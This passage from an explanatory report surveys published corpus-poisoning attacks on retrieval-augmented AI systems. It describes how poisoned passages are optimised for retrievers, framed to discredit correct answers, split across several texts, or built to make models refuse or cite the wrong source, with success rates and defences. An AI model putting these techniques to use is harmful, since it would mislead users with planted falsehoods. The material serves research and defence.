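by starting from the question and swapping words to raise the score. Zou and colleagues do this with HotFlip, a 2018 method that uses the gradient (the rate at which the score changes as the input changes) to estimate which swaps will help most, which saves trying every word in the vocabulary. This takes about 26 seconds per text, whereas copying the question takes practically no time.

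One of their target questions is who wrote the *Mission: Impossible* theme. The correct answer is Lalo Schifrin. The poisoned text made without retriever access opens with the question and then credits John Williams in ordinary prose. The optimised version opens with a jumble in which "wrote", "song" and "impossible" are still recognisable, followed by the same prose.

### How well the two-part text works

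Zou and colleagues tested the attack on 100 factual questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. The knowledge bases held 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts respectively, and the attacker added five texts for each target question. With PaLM 2 as the language model and no access to the retriever, the attack success rate was 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO.

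Access to the retriever didn't improve on this. The rates with optimised openings were 97%, 94% and 90%, even though the retriever returned slightly more of the poisoned texts on two of the three datasets. Zou and colleagues suspect that the word swaps make the text slightly less clear, and that an opening that repeats the question makes the text more effective on the model as well as easier to retrieve.

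Across all eight language models tested, the attack success rate without retriever access ranged from 88% to 99%. These models, which include GPT-4 and Llama 2, date from 2023 or earlier, and later sections give results for newer ones. The retrieval results are more useful because they don't depend on the language model.

An attack counts towards the ASR if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the system's answer, which can slightly overstate the attack's success. Zou and colleagues describe a poisoned text in which John Williams composed *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe". GPT-4 repeated this and added that the real composer was Andrew Lloyd Webber, but the automatic check scored it as a success. When the researchers judged the Natural Questions answers by hand, GPT-4's ASR fell from 97% to 92%, while PaLM 2's rose from 97% to 98%.

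They also tested each part of the text separately. The retriever returns five texts and the attacker plants five, so the poisoned share of the top five is enough to describe retrieval.

| Poisoned text | Natural Questions: share of top five | Natural Questions: ASR | HotpotQA: share of top five | HotpotQA: ASR | MS-MARCO: share of top five | MS-MARCO: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 100% | 3% | 100% | 6% | 100% | 2% |
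| False passage alone | 48% | 69% | 99% | 100% | 36% | 57% |
| Question, then false passage | 96% | 97% | 100% | 99% | 89% | 91% |

On Natural Questions, the false passage alone did much better than the question alone but filled only about half of the top five retrieval results. Joining the question and the passage fixed the retrieval problem and raised the attack success rate from 69% to 97%.

HotpotQA is an exception. False passages filled 99% of the top five results there without the question added, and adding it did not improve this. An ordinary passage met both conditions by itself, possibly because HotpotQA's questions tend to be long and to name specific people and works, so a passage that answers one shares much of its wording. An attacker who chooses a specific enough question may therefore be able to avoid starting a forum comment with a search query, which would look odd.

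The attack was less effective when Zou and colleagues tested it on an agent, a language model that reasons step by step and decides what to search for. The ASR fell to 72%, 58% and 52% on the three datasets. They don't explain the drop, but a plausible reason is that the retriever was comparing the poisoned texts with the agent's search terms, whereas the attacker had matched them to the user's question.

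Precise targeting also requires that the poisoned texts not be retrieved for other questions. Zou and colleagues tested this with 1,000 non-target questions from Natural Questions. The retriever returned a poisoned text for 0.3% of them, and no answers changed. With the optimised texts, it returned one for 0.9% of the questions, and 0.4% of the 1,000 answers changed. In their example, the retriever returned a text about the number of Death Stars in *Star Wars* for a question about how many seasons *The Clone Wars* has.

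These figures are encouraging for an attacker, but the test was easy. Most randomly drawn questions are about unrelated subjects, and no text about the target would be similar enough to them to be retrieved. A harder test for the Willoughby attack would be to ask who played Colonel Brandon in the same film.

### Aiming at a topic

An attacker rarely knows how users will phrase a question, and often wants to target more than one. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) point out that earlier attacks mostly targeted either one known question or every question, whereas people who manipulate search rankings usually care about a subject, such as a public figure. The paper compares all three aims on nine retrievers, using the 8.8 million passages of MS-MARCO.

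In this attack, each poisoned passage starts with a fixed statement that the attacker wants people to see, followed by 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that serve only to raise the passage's retrieval score. The attacker has a copy of the retriever but can't read the knowledge base.

To aim at a topic, the attacker collects a sample $Q$ of questions about it and tries to make the passage $p$ similar to all of them on average. For dot products, this average simplifies:

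$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\mathrm{Emb}(q)\cdot\mathrm{Emb}(p) = \left(\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\mathrm{Emb}(q)\right)\cdot\mathrm{Emb}(p)$$

The bracketed term on the right is the centroid, the average of the questions' embeddings. The attacker only has to find a text that scores highly against this single point, however many questions are in the sample. An attacker who can plant several passages first groups similar questions using k-means, a standard clustering method, and then aims one passage at each group's centroid.

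GASLITE, Ben-Tov and Sharif's method for choosing the words of a poisoned text, builds on HotFlip. It changes several tokens in each round and averages several gradient estimates to choose better swaps. An attacker can submit only text to a wiki or forum, so GASLITE also checks that the retriever will split the finished text into the same tokens the attacker optimised. An older attack that skipped this check sometimes did worse than repeating the question, mainly because its tokens turned into different ones when written out as text.

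| Target | Poisoned passages | Share of knowledge base | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known question | 1 | 0.00001% | First place for every question tested, on all nine retrievers |
| A topic | 10 | 0.0001% | Top ten for over half of unseen questions, on six of nine retrievers |
| Any question | 100 | 0.001% | Top ten for 5–20% of unseen questions, on most retrievers |

For a single question, no attack on the retriever can do better than this. The cruder method of repeating the question worked far less well in Ben-Tov and Sharif's experiments than in Zou and colleagues'. With ANCE, a retriever used in both studies, it put the passage in the top ten for only 31% of questions, whereas Zou and colleagues' texts filled 96% of the top five on Natural Questions. This is probably because Ben-Tov and Sharif added the question to toxic statements that had nothing to do with it and never reached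 the top ten unaided, while Zou and colleagues' false passages were already about the right subject. Copying the question therefore seems to work well when the text is relevant, but can't reliably get irrelevant text retrieved.

The topic experiments covered eight subjects, including Harry Potter, using negative statements GPT-4 wrote about each. The attacker saw half of the MS-MARCO questions on a subject, and the researchers tested the attack on the other half. Repeating the sample questions failed on every retriever except Contriever, so someone attacking a topic needs a copy of the retriever more than someone attacking one question does. But even where the optimised passages missed the top ten, at least one was almost always in the top 100, which could be enough in a system that passes a long list of candidates to a reranker.

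Whether an attacker can get a copy of the retriever depends on the system. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that seven of the ten best-performing retrievers at the time were open source, and that real products use such models. Operators of large commercial search engines don't publish theirs. A later section covers how attackers without a copy tune a text using feedback alone.

### Aiming at a trigger word

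*Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) targets questions by the words they contain instead of by their meaning. The attacker picks a trigger word or name, such as "LeBron James", and wants one poisoned document to be retrieved whenever a question contains it, whatever else the question is about, and at no other time. A question about "the Lakers' most famous forward" would be on the same topic but shouldn't retrieve the document, because it doesn't contain the trigger.

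To build the document, the attacker takes $n$ unrelated questions without the trigger, $q_1, \dots, q_n$, and makes a second version of each with the trigger $s$ added at the end. The attacker then searches for a text $p$ that minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[\mathrm{sim}(p,\ q_j) - \mathrm{sim}(p,\ q_j \oplus s)\Big]$$

If a text has a similarity of 0.3 to the plain questions and 0.8 to the versions with the trigger, then $L$ is −0.5. The attacker can lower $L$ further by making the text more similar to the questions with the trigger or less similar to the plain ones.

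The first term sets Chaudhari and colleagues' attack apart because it directly penalises similarity to the unwanted questions. Zou and colleagues and Ben-Tov and Sharif only reward similarity to the wanted questions, and rely on honest passages to outrank the malicious text for the unwanted ones, as $D_2$ and $D_3$ do for $r$ in the example above. Penalising similarity is closer to the full meaning of targeting precision, but a low $L$ doesn't guarantee a place in the top $k$, since the formula doesn't include the competing passages.

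Chaudhari and colleagues tried a simpler alternative, a document that just repeats the trigger, but it never reached the top $k$. They also looked for ways to predict whether a given word would work as a trigger, which suggests that some words don't.

The poisoned text has three parts. The first is optimised to get the text retrieved, the second is optimised to bypass the language model's safety training, and the third gives the model a command, such as to refuse to answer or to give a biased opinion. In this report's terms, the text is both poisoning and injection. All three parts have to fit within one passage, or the retriever might return the first without the others.

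Chaudhari and colleagues tested 13 triggers, three retrievers and seven language models. Their attack also succeeded against Chat with RTX, an Nvidia program that answers questions from files on the user's own computer, although they didn't know its internal workings. This setting favours the attacker in one respect, because getting one strange file onto someone's computer by email is easier than keeping it on Wikipedia, where other people would read it.

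### Aiming at every question

The broadest attack is also the oldest of the four. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, wanted passages that a retriever would return for almost anything a user might ask. They started from random passages, used HotFlip to swap tokens over 5,000 steps, and aimed at the centroids of clusters of training questions. They counted a success whenever at least one of their passages appeared in the top 20 for a new question. On Natural Questions, the success rates were as follows:

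| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, further trained on MS-MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the knowledge base, the rate was at least 50% on all of these retrievers. A single passage was retrieved for most questions on Contriever but for almost none on the others.

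The attack depends on building passages for the retriever that the target system uses. Passages that Zhong and colleagues built for one retriever succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on a similar one and never on a different type. They also never succeeded against BM25, an older method that scores passages by the words they share with the question and uses no embeddings.

*Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) notes that Zhong and colleagues also assume the attacker has a complete training set of questions, which for Natural Questions means more than 130,000. This requirement is easier to meet because the questions needn't come from the system under attack. Fifty passages built from Natural Questions reached 94% of questions in a collection about finance, at least with Contriever.

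It is less clear how much this retrieval helps the attacker. The passages are strings of unrelated words, and when Zou and colleagues tried the same attack on a full RAG system, the poisoned texts made up 99% of the top five results, but the system gave the attacker's answer 1% of the time. Zhong and colleagues tried to include a message by opening their passages with a fixed conspiracy claim about chemtrails and optimising only the rest. With Contriever, this cut the success rate from 84.2% to 11.7% for one passage, and from 98.1% to 59.6% for ten.

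Even a text retrieved for every question would have limited use for spreading falsehoods, since a claim about chemtrails doesn't answer a question about who played Willoughby. The attacker would probably do better to plant a command, or to fill the top $k$ with junk so that legitimate passages don't reach the model.

### Why breadth is expensive

The two-number example shows the basic difficulty of getting one text retrieved for both $q$ and $r$. The centroid of the two question embeddings is (0.4, 0.8), and an embedding of length 1 in that direction is about (0.45, 0.89). A text with this embedding scores 0.89 for both questions, which ranks it second for $r$, ahead of $D_2$'s 0.8, but behind both $D_1$ and $D_2$ for $q$.

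A text at (0.57, 0.82) would just make the top two for both questions, but the attacker would have to know the honest passages' scores to find this out. The compromise gets worse as the questions become more varied, because the centroid moves further from each question, while every question still has honest passages written specifically about its subject. The attacker can address this by dividing the questions into groups and writing a text for each group, which is why broad attacks need more texts.

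Alternatively, suitable wording may exist but the search fails to find it. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this by inserting the ideal embeddings, one at each centroid, directly into the index. In the topic attack, their real passages achieved most of the success of these ideal embeddings on every retriever. So for attacks that aim at centroids, better wording would help little, and the remaining way to reach more questions is to add more passages. The same simulation suggests that going from 100 passages to 1,000 would keep raising the success rate of the attack on all questions.

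Retrievers that use the dot product are easier to attack because longer embeddings score higher. If the attacker can find a text whose embedding points at the centroid and is twice as long, at (0.9, 1.8), it scores 1.8 for both $q$ and $r$ and beats every legitimate passage. Zhong and colleagues found that their passages for Contriever had unusually long embeddings. An operator can easily block this attack by capping the length. A suitable cap reduced the success rate of an attack with 50 passages from 99.4% to 0.6%, and lowered the retriever's accuracy on legitimate passages from 56.7% to 53.4%.

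Embedding length helps to explain why some retrievers are much easier to attack than others. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that retrievers using the dot product were generally more vulnerable than those using cosine similarity, which ignores length. Retrievers that bunch their embeddings tightly also tended to be more vulnerable, which makes sense because a centroid is then closer to each embedding. Contriever was unusually vulnerable, and one poisoned passage reached the top ten for every unseen question on a topic. Many poisoning studies use Contriever, so their results for broad attacks probably overstate the risk to other systems.

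Attacks on a single question don't need the extra vector length. Zou and colleagues attacked Natural Questions without access to the retriever, and their attack success rate rose from 97% to 99% when they switched from the dot product to cosine similarity, which ignores vector length.

Broad attacks can also be detected by their wording. A search for text near the centroid tends to produce gibberish, because people don't normally write sentences that are somewhat about basketball, plant diseases and the Supreme Court at once. Zhong and colleagues found that they could separate their passages from real Wikipedia text almost perfectly by using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to measure how improbable the wording was.

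Ben-Tov and Sharif found a way around this filter, though. It also caught their original passages, but after they added a penalty for improbable wording to the search, the new passages got past it and kept most of their success. They tested this on topics, where fluent text is probably easier to produce because the questions share a subject. The result doesn't show that an attacker could write fluent text that is retrieved for every question.

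The small percentages in these papers can mislead an attacker who has to post in public. Ten passages are 0.0001% of MS-MARCO only because MS-MARCO is so large, and moderators don't judge a comment by its share of the index. To place ten passages, the attacker needs ten comments that end in strange text to all stay up until ingestion. A single comment in plain English about a single question is much more likely to last that long.

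## Why the model repeats what it retrieves

A poisoned text that reaches the top $k$ usually has legitimate passages beside it. Zou and colleagues' standard attack largely avoided this problem by filling the whole top five with poisoned texts. An outsider who can get only one comment past the moderators has a harder task, because the model receives four legitimate passages along with the false one and may also have learned the right answer in training.

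Honest passages often don't contradict a poisoned text, because a passage can be about the right subject without containing the answer. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) took 50 questions from Natural Questions, with no attack under way, and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge how many of the top five passages supported the correct answer. For most questions, fewer than three did, and only a few questions had four. When a single poisoned text is retrieved, there may therefore be only one or two passages that contradict it.

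### What decides between conflicting passages

The number of passages on each side does matter. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues added texts supporting the correct answer, the success rate of a plain false passage fell from 69% to 14%. (The 14% is from their results table; their text gives 1%.) Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026), in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, found a smaller effect. Giving a system a second database, a clean copy of the first, lowered the attack success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Planting the poisoned texts in the copy as well raised the rate by 11.0 points, to slightly above its original level. So the balance between the two sides seems to matter more than the absolute number of texts.

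The model is also more likely to repeat a passage that addresses the question directly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, like Zou and colleagues, began their poisoned texts with the target question. When they moved it to the end, the retriever still returned 98% of the texts, but the success rate of one version of the attack fell from 97% to 78%. Since retrieval didn't change, the drop must come from how the language model reads the passage. Honest documents rarely open with the user's exact question, so the attacker gains an advantage unrelated to evidence.

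A claim can be more persuasive when it seems authoritative or recent. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared several ways of writing a single poisoned text. On four smaller models, a passage that simply asserted the false answer succeeded 54.7% of the time. An attack that cited invented experts or institutions succeeded 73.9% of the time, and one that presented the false answer as newer information succeeded 76.5% of the time. The passages also differ in other ways, so the gaps don't measure the effect of authority or recency alone.

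Finally, according to earlier studies that Zhurekbay and colleagues cite, models often follow a retrieved passage even when it contradicts what they learned in training, if the passage is coherent and sounds authoritative. Developers mostly want this, since retrieval is meant to supply facts newer than the training data. It is also why Ahmed and colleagues' outdated documents could make models abandon correct answers without an attacker. A model that always relied on its training would resist poisoning, but it could not answer questions about recent changes, such as a policy updated last week.

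### From outnumbering to discrediting

Early attacks relied heavily on inserting many poisoned texts for each question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks* describes CorruptRAG, an attack that uses only one text per question to discredit the honest passages. The attacker begins the text with the question, then warns that many outdated sources give the correct answer, which is named, and claims that the latest data confirm the false one. The attacker needs to know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system before the attack.

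A false claim planted with this template may not carry over to related questions. In an example from Zhang, Chen and colleagues, a text made from the template might get the system to answer "the 19th century" when asked "What century do we live in?", but the system still correctly says no when asked whether we are living in the 19th century. To address this, they made a second version, in which a language model rewrites the template as a short passage of ordinary prose.

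They tested both versions on 100 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, using a retriever that returned five texts. The language models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo. CorruptRAG succeeded 84–98% of the time, compared with 52–83% for a single text of the kind Zou and colleagues wrote without access to the retriever. The retriever returned nearly all of the texts in both attacks, so almost all of the improvement came from how the models responded to them. Adding texts that supported the correct answer had nearly stopped the plain false passage from working, but it only reduced CorruptRAG's success rate from 95–97% to about 80%. This is probably because CorruptRAG's text describes the opposing sources as outdated, so adding more of them has less effect.

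DenialRAG goes further by explaining why people believed the correct answer. Zhurekbay and colleagues say that earlier single-text attacks typically avoided naming and refuting the correct answer for fear of reminding the model of what it knows. Lu and colleagues' passage about Willoughby, with its story of a labelling error, has much the same form as DenialRAG's text.

To write the poisoned passage, a language model first identifies the question's key terms and the type of answer the question calls for. It then writes at most 100 words that assert the false answer, include the key terms, explain away the correct answer and end by citing some official record. One target question is how many episodes season 4 of the television series *Chicago Fire* has. The correct answer is 23 and the attacker wants 24. The poisoned passage falsely claims that 23 comes from early summaries that counted a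 two-part finale as one episode, which is the kind of mistake people do make.

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested which parts of the passage mattered, using four models. On Natural Questions, the average success rates were:

| Version of the passage | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full passage | 79.0% |
| One-sentence denial without the explanation | 75.8% |
| Denial that doesn't name the correct answer | 70.8% |
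| Denial moved to the end | 65.0% |
| No denial | 58.5% |

The denial matters most. The elaborate explanation adds only about three points here, although it adds more on MS-MARCO. Contrary to the usual worry, naming the correct answer helps the attacker. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that the denial works better when it refers to the exact answer the model would otherwise give.

Zhurekbay and colleagues also varied how many passages surrounded the poisoned one. With Mistral-7B, the attack succeeded 87% of the time when the poisoned passage was alone and 93% when it was among 19 clean passages. With LLaMA-3.1-8B, the rates were 86% and 83%. These results seem to conflict with the finding that correct texts weaken an attack, but the clean passages were whatever the retriever ranked next, and many of them probably didn't contain the answer. The poisoned passage's position in the list made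 little difference. They ran these tests only on these two models, both of which are small.

Their main experiment tested five single-text attacks on eight models. The table shows the average of each attack's success rates on the three question sets.

| Model | Plain assertion | Invented authorities | Direct instruction | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 85% | 49% | 77% | 90% |
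| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 53% | 79% | 87% | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 73% | 87% | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-5-mini | 47% | 60% | 88% | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 45% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 94% | 84% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 55% | 79% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 44% | 37% | 52% | 52% |

No attack works best on every model, so an attacker who doesn't know which model a system uses can't be sure which wording to choose. The direct instruction is a prompt injection rather than a false claim, and its success rate ranges from 37% to 94%.

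The rates also depend a good deal on the experimental set-up. CorruptRAG succeeded against GPT-4o 84–89% of the time in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' tests, but 46% of the time on average in Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests. Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack, which makes the attacker's task harder. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the rate for GPT-4o-mini fell much less.

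### Spreading the claim over several texts

The texts in these attacks state the false answer outright, which makes them easier for a moderator or filter to spot. Two other attacks combine several texts, each of which is supposed to look harmless.

In Micro-Collaborative Poisoning, the attacker writes five passages of about 120 words for each question. By default, only 19–29 words of each passage serve the false claim, and the rest is ordinary background. Each passage serves the claim in a different way. One emphasises details that make the false answer seem plausible, another blurs the difference between the two answers, and another is written as if the false answer were already established. For the Willoughby question, that last passage could be about the film's costumes and mention in passing what Hugh Grant wore in the role. Only one of the five supports the claim even somewhat explicitly,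 and none may mention the correct answer.

Pereira and colleagues ran the attack in 108 configurations, combining two datasets, three retrievers, three values of $k$, three database arrangements and two language models (Llama 4 Scout and gpt-oss-120b). They used regression to estimate each factor's separate effect on the success rate. Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the rate by 7.6 points. This fits the design of the attack, because its weak hints need to be retrieved together. Using gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout raised the rate by 8.8 points, and using a retriever that takes account of links between documents lowered it by 6.4 points.

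The attacker's passages are harder to recognise than those in a direct attack. When Pereira and colleagues scored each sentence for signs of poisoning, most of the material came out as normal, while much more of the material in a direct attack was flagged. However, they designed the score themselves, and it gives the most points to sentences that state the false answer, so an attack that mostly avoids stating it is almost certain to look normal. A better test would be whether human moderators or an independent filter notice the passages.

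In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use only two texts and leave the model to draw the false conclusion. For the *Chicago Fire* question, they invent a similar series called *Seattle Fire*. One text says that its fourth season has 26 episodes, and the other says that the fourth seasons of the two series have the same number of episodes. A model that combines them will conclude that the fourth season of *Chicago Fire* has 26 episodes, although neither text says so.

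With these two texts among ten retrieved passages, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the false answer to 88.0% of the Natural Questions targets. The logical trap alone achieved 42.0%. The rest came from adding suffixes, which are short notes that resemble database metadata and declare a statement authoritative or tell the reader to treat two things as identical. Most of the improvement appeared when Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tried up to 25 variants for each question and kept one that worked. They credit much of the gain to their method of finding suffixes that work for many questions, but the best shared suffixes reached 50.0%, the same as suffixes picked at random.

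The attack therefore needs many queries. The search for shared suffixes took 4,000 calls to the target model, or about 40 for each of the 100 questions, and tuning for individual questions added about two more for each. The operator of a public chatbot might notice or limit this traffic.

It is also debatable how inconspicuous the finished texts are. Each begins with the target question and ends with a list of its keywords, so in the published example, a text about *Seattle Fire* opens by asking about *Chicago Fire*. The model could take the 26 that follows as the answer without reasoning through the other text. A Wikipedia editor would surely remove a paragraph containing a fake system note. But when an automatic filter removed passages that drew unusually high attention from the model, InceptionRAG still succeeded 72.3% of the time on Natural Questions, while no rival attack exceeded 16.7%.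 The attack is considerably weaker when the model answers from each passage separately, because the model no longer sees the two halves together.

InceptionRAG and Micro-Collaborative Poisoning are less reliable before retrieval because they split the false claim across several texts, any of which moderation may remove. If each text independently has a 50% chance of surviving moderation, a DenialRAG passage gets in half the time, both InceptionRAG texts a quarter of the time, and all five Micro-Collaborative texts about 3% of the time. Micro-Collaborative Poisoning can still have some effect if only two or three texts survive, but InceptionRAG needs both of its texts for the inference to work. Splitting the claim is therefore worthwhile mainly when an explicit false statement would be very unlikely to survive moderation.

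### Promotions, refusals and borrowed citations

These experiments all aim for a specific wrong answer to a factual question. Promoting a product is easier in some ways. "Which headphones should I buy?" usually has no single correct answer, so neither a fact in the model's memory nor an honest review of a rival brand contradicts the recommendation. The product only has to appear in the answer, although the attacker would prefer it to come first. Success rates for factual questions may therefore be a poor guide to how often promotion succeeds, and CorruptRAG's method of declaring the correct answer outdated doesn't apply directly.

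Other attackers may want the system to give no answer. *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) describes work by Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, who showed that a single "blocker document" can make a RAG system refuse to answer a question. They argue that a refusal is stealthier than a false answer because a user can't fact-check it. A company could use a blocker document to keep a chatbot from answering questions about a product recall.

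A model that declines to answer when its sources conflict may avoid some false answers. In Pereira and colleagues' experiments, gpt-oss-120b refused less often than Llama 4 Scout and gave the attacker's answer more often. But a more cautious model could also be more vulnerable to blocker documents, which attackers use to make a model refuse.

Guo's own attack targets the citation as well as the answer. Readers use citations to check a system's answers, so a false claim is more convincing when it comes with a citation to a source they trust. Guo calls this citation laundering. In the Willoughby example, the system would output the claim that Hugh Grant played the role and cite a film archive's page that doesn't support it.

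In the experiments, the model received three sources for each question, two with evidence for the correct answer and one that the attacker had rewritten. A language model wrote the attacker's document in the style of an encyclopedia. Guo tried versions on the target model until one produced the false answer, which took about three queries per question. The document ended with a sentence saying that the trusted source confirmed the claim.

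On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, the share of answers containing the false claim rose from 1% to 68%, but only 13% of answers contained the claim and also cited the chosen source. Without the final sentence and a favourable order of sources, 55% of answers contained the claim and 1% also cited the chosen source. The citation is harder to obtain because it depends partly on the order of the sources, not only on which source influenced the answer. Before any attack, the model cited the second source in 25% of answers and the first in 6%. Moving the trusted source from first place to second made laundering three to four times as common.

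An outsider would find it hard to exploit this. Guo assumes that the attacker can't reorder the sources, but reports results with the trusted source in the favourable position. The attacker's final sentence also refers to that source by its number in the prompt, which someone posting a document weeks in advance would have to guess.

Guo also checked which source was responsible for the answer by removing each one in turn and measuring how much the answer changed. Of the 13 laundered answers, the attacker's document had the most influence on five, and the cited source on seven. Guo therefore treats 5%, rather than 13%, as the main result.

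Rates of citation laundering varied widely among the six models tested. The attack laundered none of the citations from Qwen2-VL-2B, which almost never cites sources in the expected format. On the same question set, it succeeded in 64% of Gemma-4-E4B's answers, or 84% when the document openly told the model what to say and cite. Guo concludes that a model's readiness to cite matters more than its size, but all six models were small, so this may not hold for the much larger models in commercial products.

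### Whether stronger models recognise false passages

One objection to these results is that better models know more and should be harder to fool, which experiments by Zhurekbay and colleagues partly support. They compared four cheaper models with four they call frontier models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash). All five attacks were less effective against the frontier group. DenialRAG fell the most, from 83.5% to 53.2%, perhaps because it names the correct answer, which gives a knowledgeable model something specific to check.

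But progress between models was uneven. DenialRAG's average success rate was 52% on GPT-4o, 69% on the newer GPT-5.2, and 40% on GPT-5.5. CorruptRAG still succeeded 79% of the time on GPT-5.5, and 91% of the time on HotpotQA. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a claim of recency is harder to reject than a plain contradiction, because a model can know that an answer used to be correct without knowing whether it has changed since. That justifies caution about facts such as who runs a company. But the number of episodes in a season that finished years ago can't change, so GPT-5.5 could in principle reject many of these updates as impossible.

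These figures may overstate how often the newest models were fooled. Like Zou and colleagues' automatic check, the scoring counts a model as fooled even when it mentions the false answer only to reject it, and Zhurekbay and colleagues don't report a manual check.

A model may also repeat a poisoned passage even when it could have answered correctly without it. Prompting GPT-5.2 to compare the passages with its own knowledge before answering cut CorruptRAG's average success rate from 84% to 6%. GPT-5.2 evidently had the knowledge to answer most of the questions, but followed the poisoned passage by default. The same step reduced the rate on GPT-5-mini only from 77% to 65%. The test didn't include GPT-5.5.

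*InceptionRAG* argues the opposite, that stronger models are more vulnerable because they are better at combining separate clues. Its attack succeeded 88.0% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46.0% on Llama-2-7B. However, Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the attack might fail on a model that weak for many reasons. Reasoning ability made little difference among the larger models, with a success rate of 80.3% on GPT-3.5-turbo and 83.6% on Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, a much more capable model. So the attack seems to require some basic competence, but there is little evidence that further improvements make a model easier to fool.

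There is no evidence of how most of the other attacks affect the strongest models. GPT-5.5 is the newest OpenAI model in any of these five papers, and none tested a Claude model. Pereira and colleagues used two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Guo tested only small models. The claim that a successful attack survives 19 clean passages is based on tests of Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B.

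The choice of questions also favours the defender. Natural Questions and HotpotQA draw on Wikipedia, which is in language models' training data, so a strong model has a fair chance of producing the right answer without retrieval. The training data can't include a company's current refund policy or the fix for a bug reported last week. A support chatbot gets many questions like these, and however capable its model is, it has only the retrieved passages to rely on.

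## How attackers test and match their text against semantic retrieval

When a model can rely only on the retrieved passages, the retriever's ranking largely determines the answer. Semantic retrieval ranks passages by comparing embeddings, and an attacker can predict much of that ranking because each similarity score depends only on the question, the passage and the encoder. An attacker with a copy of the encoder can score a passage about Hugh Grant against the Willoughby question, then revise and rescore it before submitting anything. If the legitimate passages are public, as Wikipedia's are, the attacker can score those too and estimate where the new passage would rank.

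Attackers can exploit keyword search in a similar way, raising a passage's BM25 score by including the question's words, especially those that are rare in the collection. With embeddings, a passage can also score highly by expressing the same meaning in other words, so one text can match several phrasings of a question. Strings like GASLITE's can also score highly, even though they mean little to a person.

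A draft is much harder to test against ranking that also uses links, votes or the source's reputation, because it has no links or votes yet. Ask Astro skipped Stack Overflow answers with a score of zero or below, so even a perfectly matched answer from a new account would have stayed out of the index until someone upvoted it. Attackers can fake votes, but this takes accounts and time, and leaves records on a website they don't control.

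### Three kinds of feedback

Attackers can learn how well a text works in three ways:

| Feedback | What it reveals | What the attacker needs | What a defender can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline scoring | How closely a draft matches a question | The system's embedding model or a similar one, and a guess at the question | Which model the system uses |
| Retrieval feedback | Whether a planted text reached the top k, and which passages compete with it | Permission to ask questions, and a view of the sources | The sources, or at least the full list of retrieved passages |
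| Answer feedback | Whether the whole attack worked | A planted text, and permission to ask questions | Very little, since answering is the system's purpose, but the operator can limit the number of questions |

Attackers can score their texts offline for free, without the operator seeing. The finished texts may still reveal the attack, however. *BiRD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that several texts matched to one question tend to cluster.

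Testing a planted text on the real system is slower because the attacker has to wait for ingestion after every change. If the system copies a forum once a week, testing twenty revisions takes about twenty weeks, and each revision is publicly visible while the attacker waits. Most experiments skip this wait by adding texts directly to the knowledge base. When an attack fails, the attacker also can't tell from the answer whether a moderator removed the text, the retriever ranked it too low, or the model didn't use it.

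An attacker can also work without feedback. In Zou and colleagues' attack without retriever access, the attacker copies the target question into the text. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes the copied question as the part that gets the text retrieved. Feedback is worth the effort only if it works better than copying the question.

### Moving a text from one model to another

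Offline scoring works best with the exact models the target system uses. In *Joint-GCG*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker has full copies of both the retriever and the language model. Earlier attacks often tuned a text for one and then the other, but Joint-GCG tunes it for both at once. It gives more weight to retrieval when the text scores only slightly higher than the best legitimate passage, and more weight to producing the false answer when the margin is larger.

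The attacker plants one text per question. On MS-MARCO, with Llama-3-8B as the language model, tuning raised the attack success rate from 51% to 94% when the retriever was Contriever, and from 31% to 87% when it was BGE, another open model.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested their texts on models they had not tuned the texts for. The first two rows below show how often the retriever returned the text. The last two show how often the language model gave the false answer when BGE was the retriever. All figures are for MS-MARCO.

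| Target model | Untuned text | Tuned on the other model | Tuned on the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever (retrieval) | 98% | 96% | 100% |
| BGE (retrieval) | 70% | 87% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B (false answer) | 31% | 41% | 87% |
| Qwen2-7B (false answer) | 27% | 41% | 92% |

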